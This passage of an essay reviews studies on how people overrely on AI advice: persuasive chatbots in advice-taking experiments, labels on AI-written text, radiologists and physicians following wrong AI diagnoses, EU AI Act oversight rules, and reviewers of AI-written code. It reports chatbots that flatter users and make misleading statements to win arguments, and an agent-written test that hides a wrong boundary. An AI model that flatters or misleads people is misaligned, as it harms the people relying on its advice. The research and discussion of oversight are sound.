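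This result seems to conflict with older work on human advice. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that people without feedback can judge an adviser by how often the two of them agree. If a reader is right with probability p and an independent adviser with probability q, they agree on a two-answer question with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A reader who is right 80% of the time agrees with a 90% accurate adviser on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 56%, so agreement helps her pick the better adviser. If she is right only half the time, she agrees with each of them on 50% of questions and can't use agreement to tell which is better. Participants in Jones and colleagues' first two experiments were right 49% of the time, and the researchers had also set the adviser to agree with participants in exactly two of the first four conversations.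 Judging advisers by agreement also fails when the advice depends on what the reader already thinks, as it does with a sycophantic chatbot.

### When a reliable adviser makes a mistake

Ground-truth feedback protected people from the bad adviser, but it made them more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake. In the third experiment, 67% of participants who knew that the adviser had been right four times followed it into a wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who had talked to an equally accurate adviser but received no feedback.

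Following it was not foolish. A standard rule of thumb, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that a source with s right answers out of n will be right again at (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 5/6 after four out of four. The participants' own confidence was a poor guide, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. When two independent sources disagree on a two-answer question, exactly one is right, so the chance that it is the adviser is

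(0.45 × 5/6) / (0.45 × 5/6 + 0.55 × 1/6) = 80%.

The experimenters had picked a question on which this reasoning failed. People can learn from feedback how often a source is right, which helps them decide whether to use it at all, but they can't learn from it which answer is the exception. The toxicologist who checked thirty replies and found them sound has good reason to trust the thirty-first, but that trust also makes her less likely to catch an error in it.

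Feedback in these experiments was also unusually good because it was immediate, certain, and given on every question. Jones and colleagues point out that real feedback often comes late or never, or is mixed up with other causes. They did not test partial or unreliable feedback.

### Chatbots, human advisers and bare hints

Each bare hint in the table was one line, attributed to "The LLM Assistant", naming one answer as correct. People followed the hints on the last question 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. A hint alone did little to persuade someone who was already sure, and most of the persuasion came from the explanation. But explanations also gave people something to find fault with. In the first four rounds without feedback, participants who disagreed with the chatbot came to accept true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48%. With hints, the figures were 25%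 and 32%, so those participants showed no sign of telling true from false.

The fourth experiment replaced half the chatbots with people. Without being told which kind of adviser they had, 263 American adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and got feedback after every question. Over all five conversations, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. When they disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%. People seem to start with high trust in a chatbot and lower it if they see it fail.

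| Last question | GPT-5 | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Followed after four right answers | 90% | 51% |
| Followed after two right and two wrong | 55% | 45% |
| Followed when the adviser was right | 78% | 65% |
| Followed when the adviser was wrong | 63% | 33% |

Past errors reduced how often people followed GPT-5's advice far more than they did for human advisers, whose track record made no significant difference. Even so, people followed a chatbot that had been wrong half the time about as often as a person who had always been right.

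This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source. Of the people advised by GPT-5, 94% guessed that it was an AI, but it also knew more than the human advisers and wrote messages about four times as long. Human advisers arguing for a correct answer made false statements in 35% of their conversations, such as that helium makes a balloon defy gravity, compared with 5% for GPT-5. People may have given the human advisers little credit for right answers because the advisers' reasons were so poor. Some human advisers also had to defend an answer they believed to be false. When it was in fact false, they succeeded only 26% of the time on the last question.

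Jones and colleagues also had a language model tag the conversations for fourteen features, to see which went with success. Flattery did so most consistently. When the chatbot flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of winning the argument were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened. Misleading statements were also associated with success. Appeals to authority, which a theory of source credibility would predict to work, were rare and associated with failure, though that link disappeared after adjusting for the other features. The study did not assign these tactics at random, so they may partly reflect how receptive the participant already was. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but people who said they knew more about the subject were not.

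The participants in the first three experiments were psychology undergraduates at one American university, and they received no extra pay for being right. Each had only five short conversations with the adviser. Someone who uses a model at work for a year and has something at stake may learn more, even from patchy feedback. The advisers were also trying to persuade, so the false acceptance rates may overestimate those for a chatbot that makes unintentional mistakes.

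### Text labelled as human or AI

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described algorithm appreciation, in which people give a judgment more weight because an algorithm made it. Most of the recent studies of labels on AI writing have looked for aversion.

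Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed crowd workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model. The workers chose the more readable introduction to a Wikipedia article, the clearer summary of a news story or the more persuasive paragraph. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct ones and some had the labels swapped, so that the model's text carried the words "Human Generated". These are the shares of workers who preferred the text that a person had really written:

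| | Rephrasing | Summaries | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.8% | 45.0% | 48.9% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 60.8% | 63.7% |
| Swapped labels | 31.6% | 23.5% | 31.6% |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the model's writing. When they guessed which text was human, they were right half the time for two of the tasks and 57% of the time for summaries. With labels, in most comparisons, roughly two-thirds or more chose whichever text was labeled human. The abstract's figure of "over 30%" for this preference is a relative increase. Correct labels raised the human text's share by about 15 percentage points.

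Since the same texts appeared under both labels, the label must have caused the shift. But the workers had to choose between two texts of similar quality with the labels side by side, which gives a small prejudice a large effect. They also judged readability and persuasiveness, and the task did not measure whether they would believe a false statement. Zhu and colleagues suspect that wounded human pride plays a part, but did not test this.

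Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, came closer to measuring acceptance of errors. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels, and rated their trust in the commenter at the end.

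| Label | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label, at 3.84 on average. A "human" label therefore removed most of the penalty for bad reasoning, while an "AI" label left ratings close to those given with no label, which suggests that readers favoured human authors rather than penalising AI ones. Participants in the two conditions that put the human first finished about three minutes sooner and were no less confident. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so the accurate label misled readers as much as the plain "human" one did. An overseer who receives a colleague's report marked as drafted with AI help may likewise trust the model's reasoning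 because they trust the colleague.

Three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same comments. The label barely changed their scores, but the models differed in how well they separated sound comments from fallacious ones. Gemini gave sound comments 3.59 and fallacious ones 2.35, while GPT-5.2 gave them 3.38 and 2.68. However, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models asked directly to rate their trust gave human experts higher scores than algorithms, and that the gap was smaller among larger models.

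### Advice credited to ChatGPT, students and linguists

Labels can also favour the machine. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had 87 students at the University of Osaka read thirty Japanese news articles and estimate what percentage of each a person had written. OpenAI's old GPT-2 model had written the rest. Each student then saw another estimate, from either GPT-4 or a fellow student, and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far the student moved:

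weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Students gave an average weight of 0.592 to advice credited to ChatGPT and 0.326 to advice credited to a peer. The weight measures how far a student moves from their first answer toward the advice, so a student who first says 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 60 has given it a weight of 0.5. The advice was a single number, so neither tone nor length could explain the difference. The two sources were also almost equally accurate, with GPT-4's advice averaging 0.721 and the students' 0.719 on a scale where 1 means no error.

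The students' own first estimates were about as accurate as the advice. If two equally good estimates err independently, it is best to average them, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. By that standard, the students gave too little weight to each other's advice and only a little too much to ChatGPT's.

In the 2025 sessions, participants gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.505 and academic linguists' advice a weight of 0.551. The linguists were the least accurate source, at 0.692, although Fu and Hanaki caution that the linguists, unlike the students, were not paid for accuracy. Here too, people weighted advice by what they believed about the source. *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025), a later experiment, found that participants would pay more for help from an AI detector than from peers, even though the detector helped no more than peers did. On articles written by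 the newer GPT-4o, the peers did better.

### Posts that sound like AI

Much AI text reaches readers without a label, so they have to guess whether AI was involved. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, took six real posts from before 2020 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's small Gemma 3 rewrite them. The 214 participants each rated one original and three rewritten posts without being told that AI was involved. Afterwards, they judged whether AI had altered each post.

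Rewriting made no detectable difference to trust. The average gap was 0.016 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to 0.125. Participants correctly identified 67% of the originals but only 43% of the rewritten posts. Asking the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to identify. The posts that readers trusted more included those for which the model had been told to add an idea that the original author had never supplied or checked.

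Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI rated the rewritten posts lower than the originals. The correlation was weak (r = −0.176), accounting for about 3% of the variation, and it doesn't show that suspicion lowered the ratings. Joos and colleagues asked about this cue after participants had spent several minutes deciding which posts were AI-altered, which could have affected how they remembered their earlier ratings.

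### Distrust of labels and trust in answers

People can distrust AI writing and still accept much of it because they often don't know they are reading it, which makes these findings easier to reconcile. Suppose a reader takes one point off any post she believes AI has altered. In Joos and colleagues' data, readers believed this of 43% of the rewritten posts and 22% of the originals. She would therefore rate rewritten posts only about 0.2 points lower than originals on average, because she would miss most of the rewritten posts and mark down some of the originals. Even that difference would fall outside the study's confidence interval if nothing else differed between the posts, but one about half that size would be too small to detect.

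The task also matters. Zhu and colleagues asked which text was better written, while Jones and colleagues and Fu and Hanaki asked questions that participants found hard to answer. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, an analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants supported this. An overseer consulting a model about kidney toxicity would probably prefer AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They think this aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

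Studies disagree on whether labeling a message as AI-generated makes it seem less accurate. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a policy message and told them that an AI model had written it, that a human expert had written it, or nothing about its author. The message shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the message was. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that labels did lower perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that. PsyPost notes that Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and used factual, logical messages, which may have resisted suspicion unusually well. The Debrief describes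 a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

It is also unclear what readers assume when text has no label. Participants in Joos and colleagues' study tended to presume a human author when asked. But in Nahar and colleagues' study, readers who saw no label judged fallacies as severely as those who saw an AI label. If they had also presumed a human author, we would expect them to have been as lenient as readers who were told the author was human. An explicit human label may reassure people in a way that merely assuming a human author does not, but neither study tested this.

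A label could also help by prompting readers to check a text, even if it doesn't change their opinion of it. Marginal Revolution's *Do people trust humans more than Chat GPT?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of an experiment by Joy Buchanan and William Hickman in which participants rated the accuracy of statements and could pay to check facts. Participants who had to guess the author trusted statements more when they believed a person had written them. Those who were told whether a person or ChatGPT was the author were equally sceptical of both, and paid for more fact-checks.

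## Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

Most participants in the experiments on tone, length and labels knew little about the questions they were answering. Doctors have years of training in their field, and they can often check advice against a scan or a patient's history. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of an AI's advice changes how often radiologists follow it, including when the advice is wrong, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

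### A plain answer, a ranked list and step-by-step reasoning

The study recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. All of them diagnosed the same 20 cases from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few lines about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis without any options to choose from. One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from an early-2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats.

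The plain format gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The ranked list was a differential diagnosis, a form of reasoning that doctors use routinely. It named five conditions, most likely first, and briefly justified each. The step-by-step format worked through the evidence towards one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues left GPT-4's mistakes in. Ranges in the table below cover cases with a sound explanation and cases with a faulty one.

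| | Plain answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of the advice | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Cases where GPT-4's (first) diagnosis was wrong, of 20 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Gain in accuracy over the 24 radiologists without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

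Radiologists with the ranked list accepted wrong diagnoses at least twice as often as the other groups. In three of their seven wrong cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list.

The comparison is rough, because each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and these were not all for the same cases, since GPT-4 produced each format from a separate prompt. The cases it got wrong in the ranked lists may have had more tempting wrong answers. Spitzer and colleagues also counted a radiologist as following the advice whenever her diagnosis matched GPT-4's, even if she would have made the same mistake alone. The 63% could come from a single case, since 19 of the group's 30 radiologists is 63.3%.

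Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named conditions looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. That might explain the four cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but it can't explain the three where it came second. The radiologists may also have trusted a format they knew from competent colleagues, which would make the format a style cue. The study can't separate these explanations, because the ranked list also named more conditions than the step-by-step format and gave less reasoning for each. Length probably wasn't the cause, because those two formats were about equally long. The groups found the advice similarly helpful, so the radiologists with the ranked lists apparently did not notice how often it misled them.

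Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall accuracy, 7.2 points above the plain answer and 9.7 points above the ranked list. There is little evidence in the study's figures for Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning helped doctors spot GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a plain answer. They accepted correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the reasoning was faulty, slightly more often than when it was sound. If they had been checking the steps, faulty reasoning should have made them accept the diagnosis less often.

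A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 gave better advice when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 16 cases that way and in 13 when it ranked its diagnoses, a difference of 15 percentage points in its own accuracy. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning still scored higher after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But their advantage was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, radiologists with ranked lists scored highest, at 95.8%, compared with 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with a plain answer and 77.6% without AI.

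Those percentages are consistent with only eight cases. Scores that high also suggest GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them, so we can learn little from this comparison about how doctors handle wrong advice in any format.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Doctors also learn to look for references. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which Meta's Llama 4 Scout model answers using passages retrieved from medical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a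 famous title could not influence the physicians.

CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing its advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The next table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | Physician judged at least one citation supportive | Physician judged none supportive |
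|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept her own right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%), compared with 8% of cases when no citation seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. The four studies the toxicologist opened could have had the same problem.

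The physicians were nevertheless using a good cue when they relied on citations that seemed supportive. Going by the table, CORA rather than the physician was right in 121 of 144 disagreements (84%) when a citation seemed supportive, and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. Switching was usually the better choice either way. The physicians' more common mistake was rejecting CORA's right answer, which they did 61 times. They gave up their own right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. An average gain in accuracy can therefore hide both kinds of mistake.

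The study can't establish that the citations caused physicians to switch. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing the answer, so a physician already inclined to accept the answer may have judged them more favorably. The contrast between 35% and 92% is also based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random.

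### How lay readers rated medical answers

Patients have less medical knowledge than doctors to check an answer against. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered the same questions, and four physicians graded its answers for accuracy. The researchers selected 30 answers by doctors, 30 AI answers graded as high in accuracy and 30 graded as low. In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

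| | Doctors' answers | AI answers graded high | AI answers graded low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer, from 1 to 5 | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Readers found the AI answers that had been graded low about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. Another group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and was right about half the time.

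Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences in length, emotional tone or Flesch reading ease between the three sets, and concluded that wording did not explain the ratings. Yet readers understood the doctors' answers less well. In one published example, a doctor's reply about taping an athlete's fingers contains several misspellings and an unclosed bracket, while GPT-3's reply is tidily written. The Flesch score doesn't measure that difference, so polish may still have improved the AI answers' ratings.

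The results are weaker evidence of overreliance than the paper's title suggests. An AI answer could get a low grade if three of the four physicians marked its accuracy "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes". Some of these answers may have been incomplete or debatable without being wrong, so the 87% is not a false acceptance rate. The physicians' judgments also depended on whether they knew the source. Those who knew which answers came from the AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while six others who did not know found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness.

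The lay readers rated AI and doctors' answers about equally, and physicians judging blind reached a similar verdict. More worryingly, 87% of the lay readers called the AI answers that physicians had graded low valid, not far below the 95% who said so of the high-graded ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but patients may be no better at spotting those that remain. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, and someone with the symptoms might read more carefully or seek a second opinion.

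### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Specialists also follow wrong advice that contains almost no prose. In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

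| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), even the most experienced group of radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that placed a mammogram in too high a category.

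The opening run of correct suggestions could have misled even a careful reader. Jones and colleagues' students could not use an adviser's record without feedback, but radiologists can compare a suggestion with their own reading. After ten right suggestions out of ten, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is right at 11/12. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time alone, and that her errors and the system's are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the system is

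(0.2 × 11/12) / (0.2 × 11/12 + 0.8 × 1/12) = 73%.

Over the next 40 mammograms, however, the system was right only 70% of the time. Replacing 11/12 with 0.7 and 1/12 with 0.3 lowers the result to 37%. She would have had good reason to defer to the system at first, but should usually have overruled it during these 40 mammograms. Nobody told her that it had become less reliable.

Dratsch and colleagues did not test a group without the opening run, so nobody knows how much that run contributed. The radiologists also never read the same mammograms without suggestions, and the 12 with wrong suggestions might have been harder than the rest. Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

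In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. The figures were 60% and 47% for moderately experienced readers, and 63% both times for very experienced readers. With 30 readings per group in each condition, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the inexperienced readers' drop is too large to explain by chance.

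An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A missing prompt has no tone or polish, and a category on a screen has very little. So when doctors accept a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, its fluent prose may not be the reason.

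### Planted errors and doctors trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

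The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to 22 randomly chosen doctors. The other 22 doctors saw ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. Three physicians, who did not know which group each doctor was in, graded each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors offered only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those offered some with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the group without planted errors and 76.1% in the group with them. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points before adjustment. The effect on doctors who read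 a planted error may have been even larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would lower doctors' scores. A doctor who relied on a misprinted textbook or a colleague's mistaken note would presumably do worse too, and few people would call that automation bias. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, supports the objection. The same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy about as much when it was presented as coming from a human expert as when it was presented as coming from an AI.

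The objection is strong against the claim that doctors are especially inclined to trust machines. It matters less to a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes, because doctors in the trial who had studied how to evaluate AI recommendations still missed wrong ones. The planted errors were deliberately serious, so the trial shows what happens when such errors occur, but not how often ChatGPT makes them.

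Qazi and colleagues had no group working without AI, so the 14-point gap includes both the harm from bad advice and the lost benefit of good advice. If unaided doctors would have scored 73%, the flawed recommendations did no net damage. Another trial suggests that good advice doesn't always help much. In that trial, by Goh and colleagues and reviewed by Sánchez, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the Pakistani doctors gained as little from good advice, most of the gap came from the harm done by bad advice. But they had been trained to use these models, so they may have gained more, and the two trials used different cases.

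The trial also had no untrained doctors. As Sánchez points out, it shows that training did not prevent the effect in this group, but it can't show whether training reduced it. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points, which would mean the course halved the loss, or they might have lost the same 14.

NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap", but the researchers did not vary the style of the recommendations, so nobody in the trial saw the same errors in hesitant or clumsy wording. Doctors may have followed the wrong advice because it sounded expert, because ChatGPT had been useful before, or because they had no better information.

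### Awareness as a safeguard in European law

The European Union's AI Act addresses overreliance on AI in Article 14, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and systems used in areas such as hiring. Makers must design and supply these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

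These duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in the areas the Act lists, such as hiring. According to Sánchez, the date for AI built into regulated products, which includes most medical devices that use AI, is 2 August 2028.

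The requirements for those products may also change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further acts in which the European Commission must specify which obligations may be limited for those products, and under what conditions. A general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative, like the one in Qazi and colleagues' trial, may fall outside the high-risk category if its maker does not offer it for diagnosis.

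The trials give some reason to doubt that knowing about automation bias is enough to protect doctors from it. Doctors who had taken a course in critical evaluation still did worse when the advice contained errors. But none of the trials compared doctors who were thinking about automation bias with doctors who were not, and doctors who have taken a course may not remember its warning while reading a confident diagnosis. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to receive training, a reminder when they make a decision, or neither, and give each group both sound and flawed advice. Including fluent and clumsy versions of the advice would show whether awareness keeps doctors from being swayed by fluent writing.

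Such a test would need to include correct advice too, because awareness can also make doctors too suspicious. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study. A general warning, like a hedge on every answer, doesn't tell doctors which diagnoses to doubt, so it could lead them to reject right ones along with wrong ones.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. These physicians scored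 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most encouraging result for a remedy among these trials, but it is not a test of awareness alone. The trial presented the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects. A traffic light also works only if the other models detect the mistake, and they may be better at detecting errors that a researcher planted than errors they would have made themselves.

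Some proposals ask doctors to form their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, but they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether the order helped. Forming a diagnosis first may also make the AI's advice less useful, since Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which computer suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before a first hypothesis but helped little afterwards.

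Hospitals will need a way to tell whether oversight is working. Sánchez warns that a doctor can satisfy a rule requiring human involvement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it, and proposes studying how often doctors override the AI. An override rate near zero could mean that doctors have stopped checking, or that the system is almost always right. Hospitals can only tell which by using cases with a known answer, including some where the AI is wrong.

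## Programmers who review AI-written code

Software teams usually want a second person to check a change before it takes effect. On sites such as GitHub, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes with a description of what they do. Reviewers read the changed lines, comment on them, and either ask for corrections or approve the request so that someone can merge it into the project's code. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, now submit their own pull requests.

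Clear names, helpful comments and passing tests used to take a programmer some effort, and someone who made that effort had usually thought about the problem too. A reviewer could reasonably treat them as a sign that the programmer had been careful with the logic. An AI agent can add all three to wrong code as easily as to correct code.

### A tidy function with one wrong symbol

Suppose a water laboratory has a written rule that it must retest any sample with 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre or more. An agent submits this function in the programming language Python, together with a test:

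```python
RETEST_LIMIT_MG_PER_L = 50

def needs_retest(nitrate_mg_per_l: float) -> bool:
    """Return True if the nitrate level is over the retest limit."""
    return nitrate_mg_per_l > RETEST_LIMIT_MG_PER_L

def test_needs_retest():
    assert not needs_retest(49)   # below the limit
    assert not needs_retest(50)   # at the limit
    assert needs_retest(51)       # over the limit
```

The names are clear, the comment matches the code, and the test covers the boundary, which careless programmers often forget. But the rule is "50 or more", so the function needs `>=` (at least) instead of `>` (more than). As written, a sample at exactly 50 won't get a retest.

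| Check | Does it find the mistake? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Run the supplied test | No | The test expects the wrong answer at 50 |
| Measure how many lines the test runs | No | It runs all of them |
| Change `>` to `>=` and see whether the test fails | No | It does fail, which such tools count as the sign of a good test |
| Compare the code with its comment | No | Both leave out a sample at exactly 50 |
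| Compare the code with the written rule | Yes, if the reviewer thinks about the boundary | The rule includes 50 |
| Write a new test from the rule, without looking at the code | Yes, if it tries 50 | The new test expects a retest |
| Compare the results with the laboratory's past decisions | Only if a past sample measured exactly 50 | The two decisions differ |

The first four checks compare parts of the pull request with one another, and all those parts contain the same misreading. The last three use information from outside the pull request. The supplied test also makes the mistake harder to fix, because a programmer who later corrects the symbol will see the test fail and may think she has broken something.

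A person who tested the value 50 would at least have thought about the boundary, and a reviewer could ask why she expected that result. She could still have made the same mistake in both the function and the test. But a model can write the test just by reading the function and recording what it does.

### What programmers write about polished code

Many programmers believe that polished code makes reviewers careless. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and randomly sampled 3,100 of the recent ones about code review. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the opinions in them and attached a quotation to each label. The final labels came from 2,669 of the documents. The researchers then turned these opinions, largely by hand, into a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

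Code has surface plausibility when it reads as clean and follows the usual conventions of the language. Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers give such code less attention and therefore find fewer faults. One practitioner wrote that reviewers "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster".

In the theory, a sceptical reviewer who expects AI code to be wrong reads it more closely and finds more faults, but takes longer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that scepticism can offset the effect of surface plausibility, although polish also tends to make reviewers less sceptical. Reviewers become more sceptical when they notice that an agent's output varies from one run to the next.

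Attention would not be enough to catch the nitrate mistake, however, because the function does not show that the rule includes 50. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call code opacity. When no person decided why the code should work as it does, the reviewer has nobody to ask and may not know the correct behaviour.

This theory is based on testimony from people who write about AI and code review. They include enthusiasts, companies that sell review tools and teams that have just had an accident, and some of the posts may be AI-written. An opinion may also appear often because programmers repeat what they have read. Nobody watched the reviewers work or counted the faults they missed. Agarwal and colleagues present the links in their theory as proposals for others to test.

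### Duplicate code and polite comments

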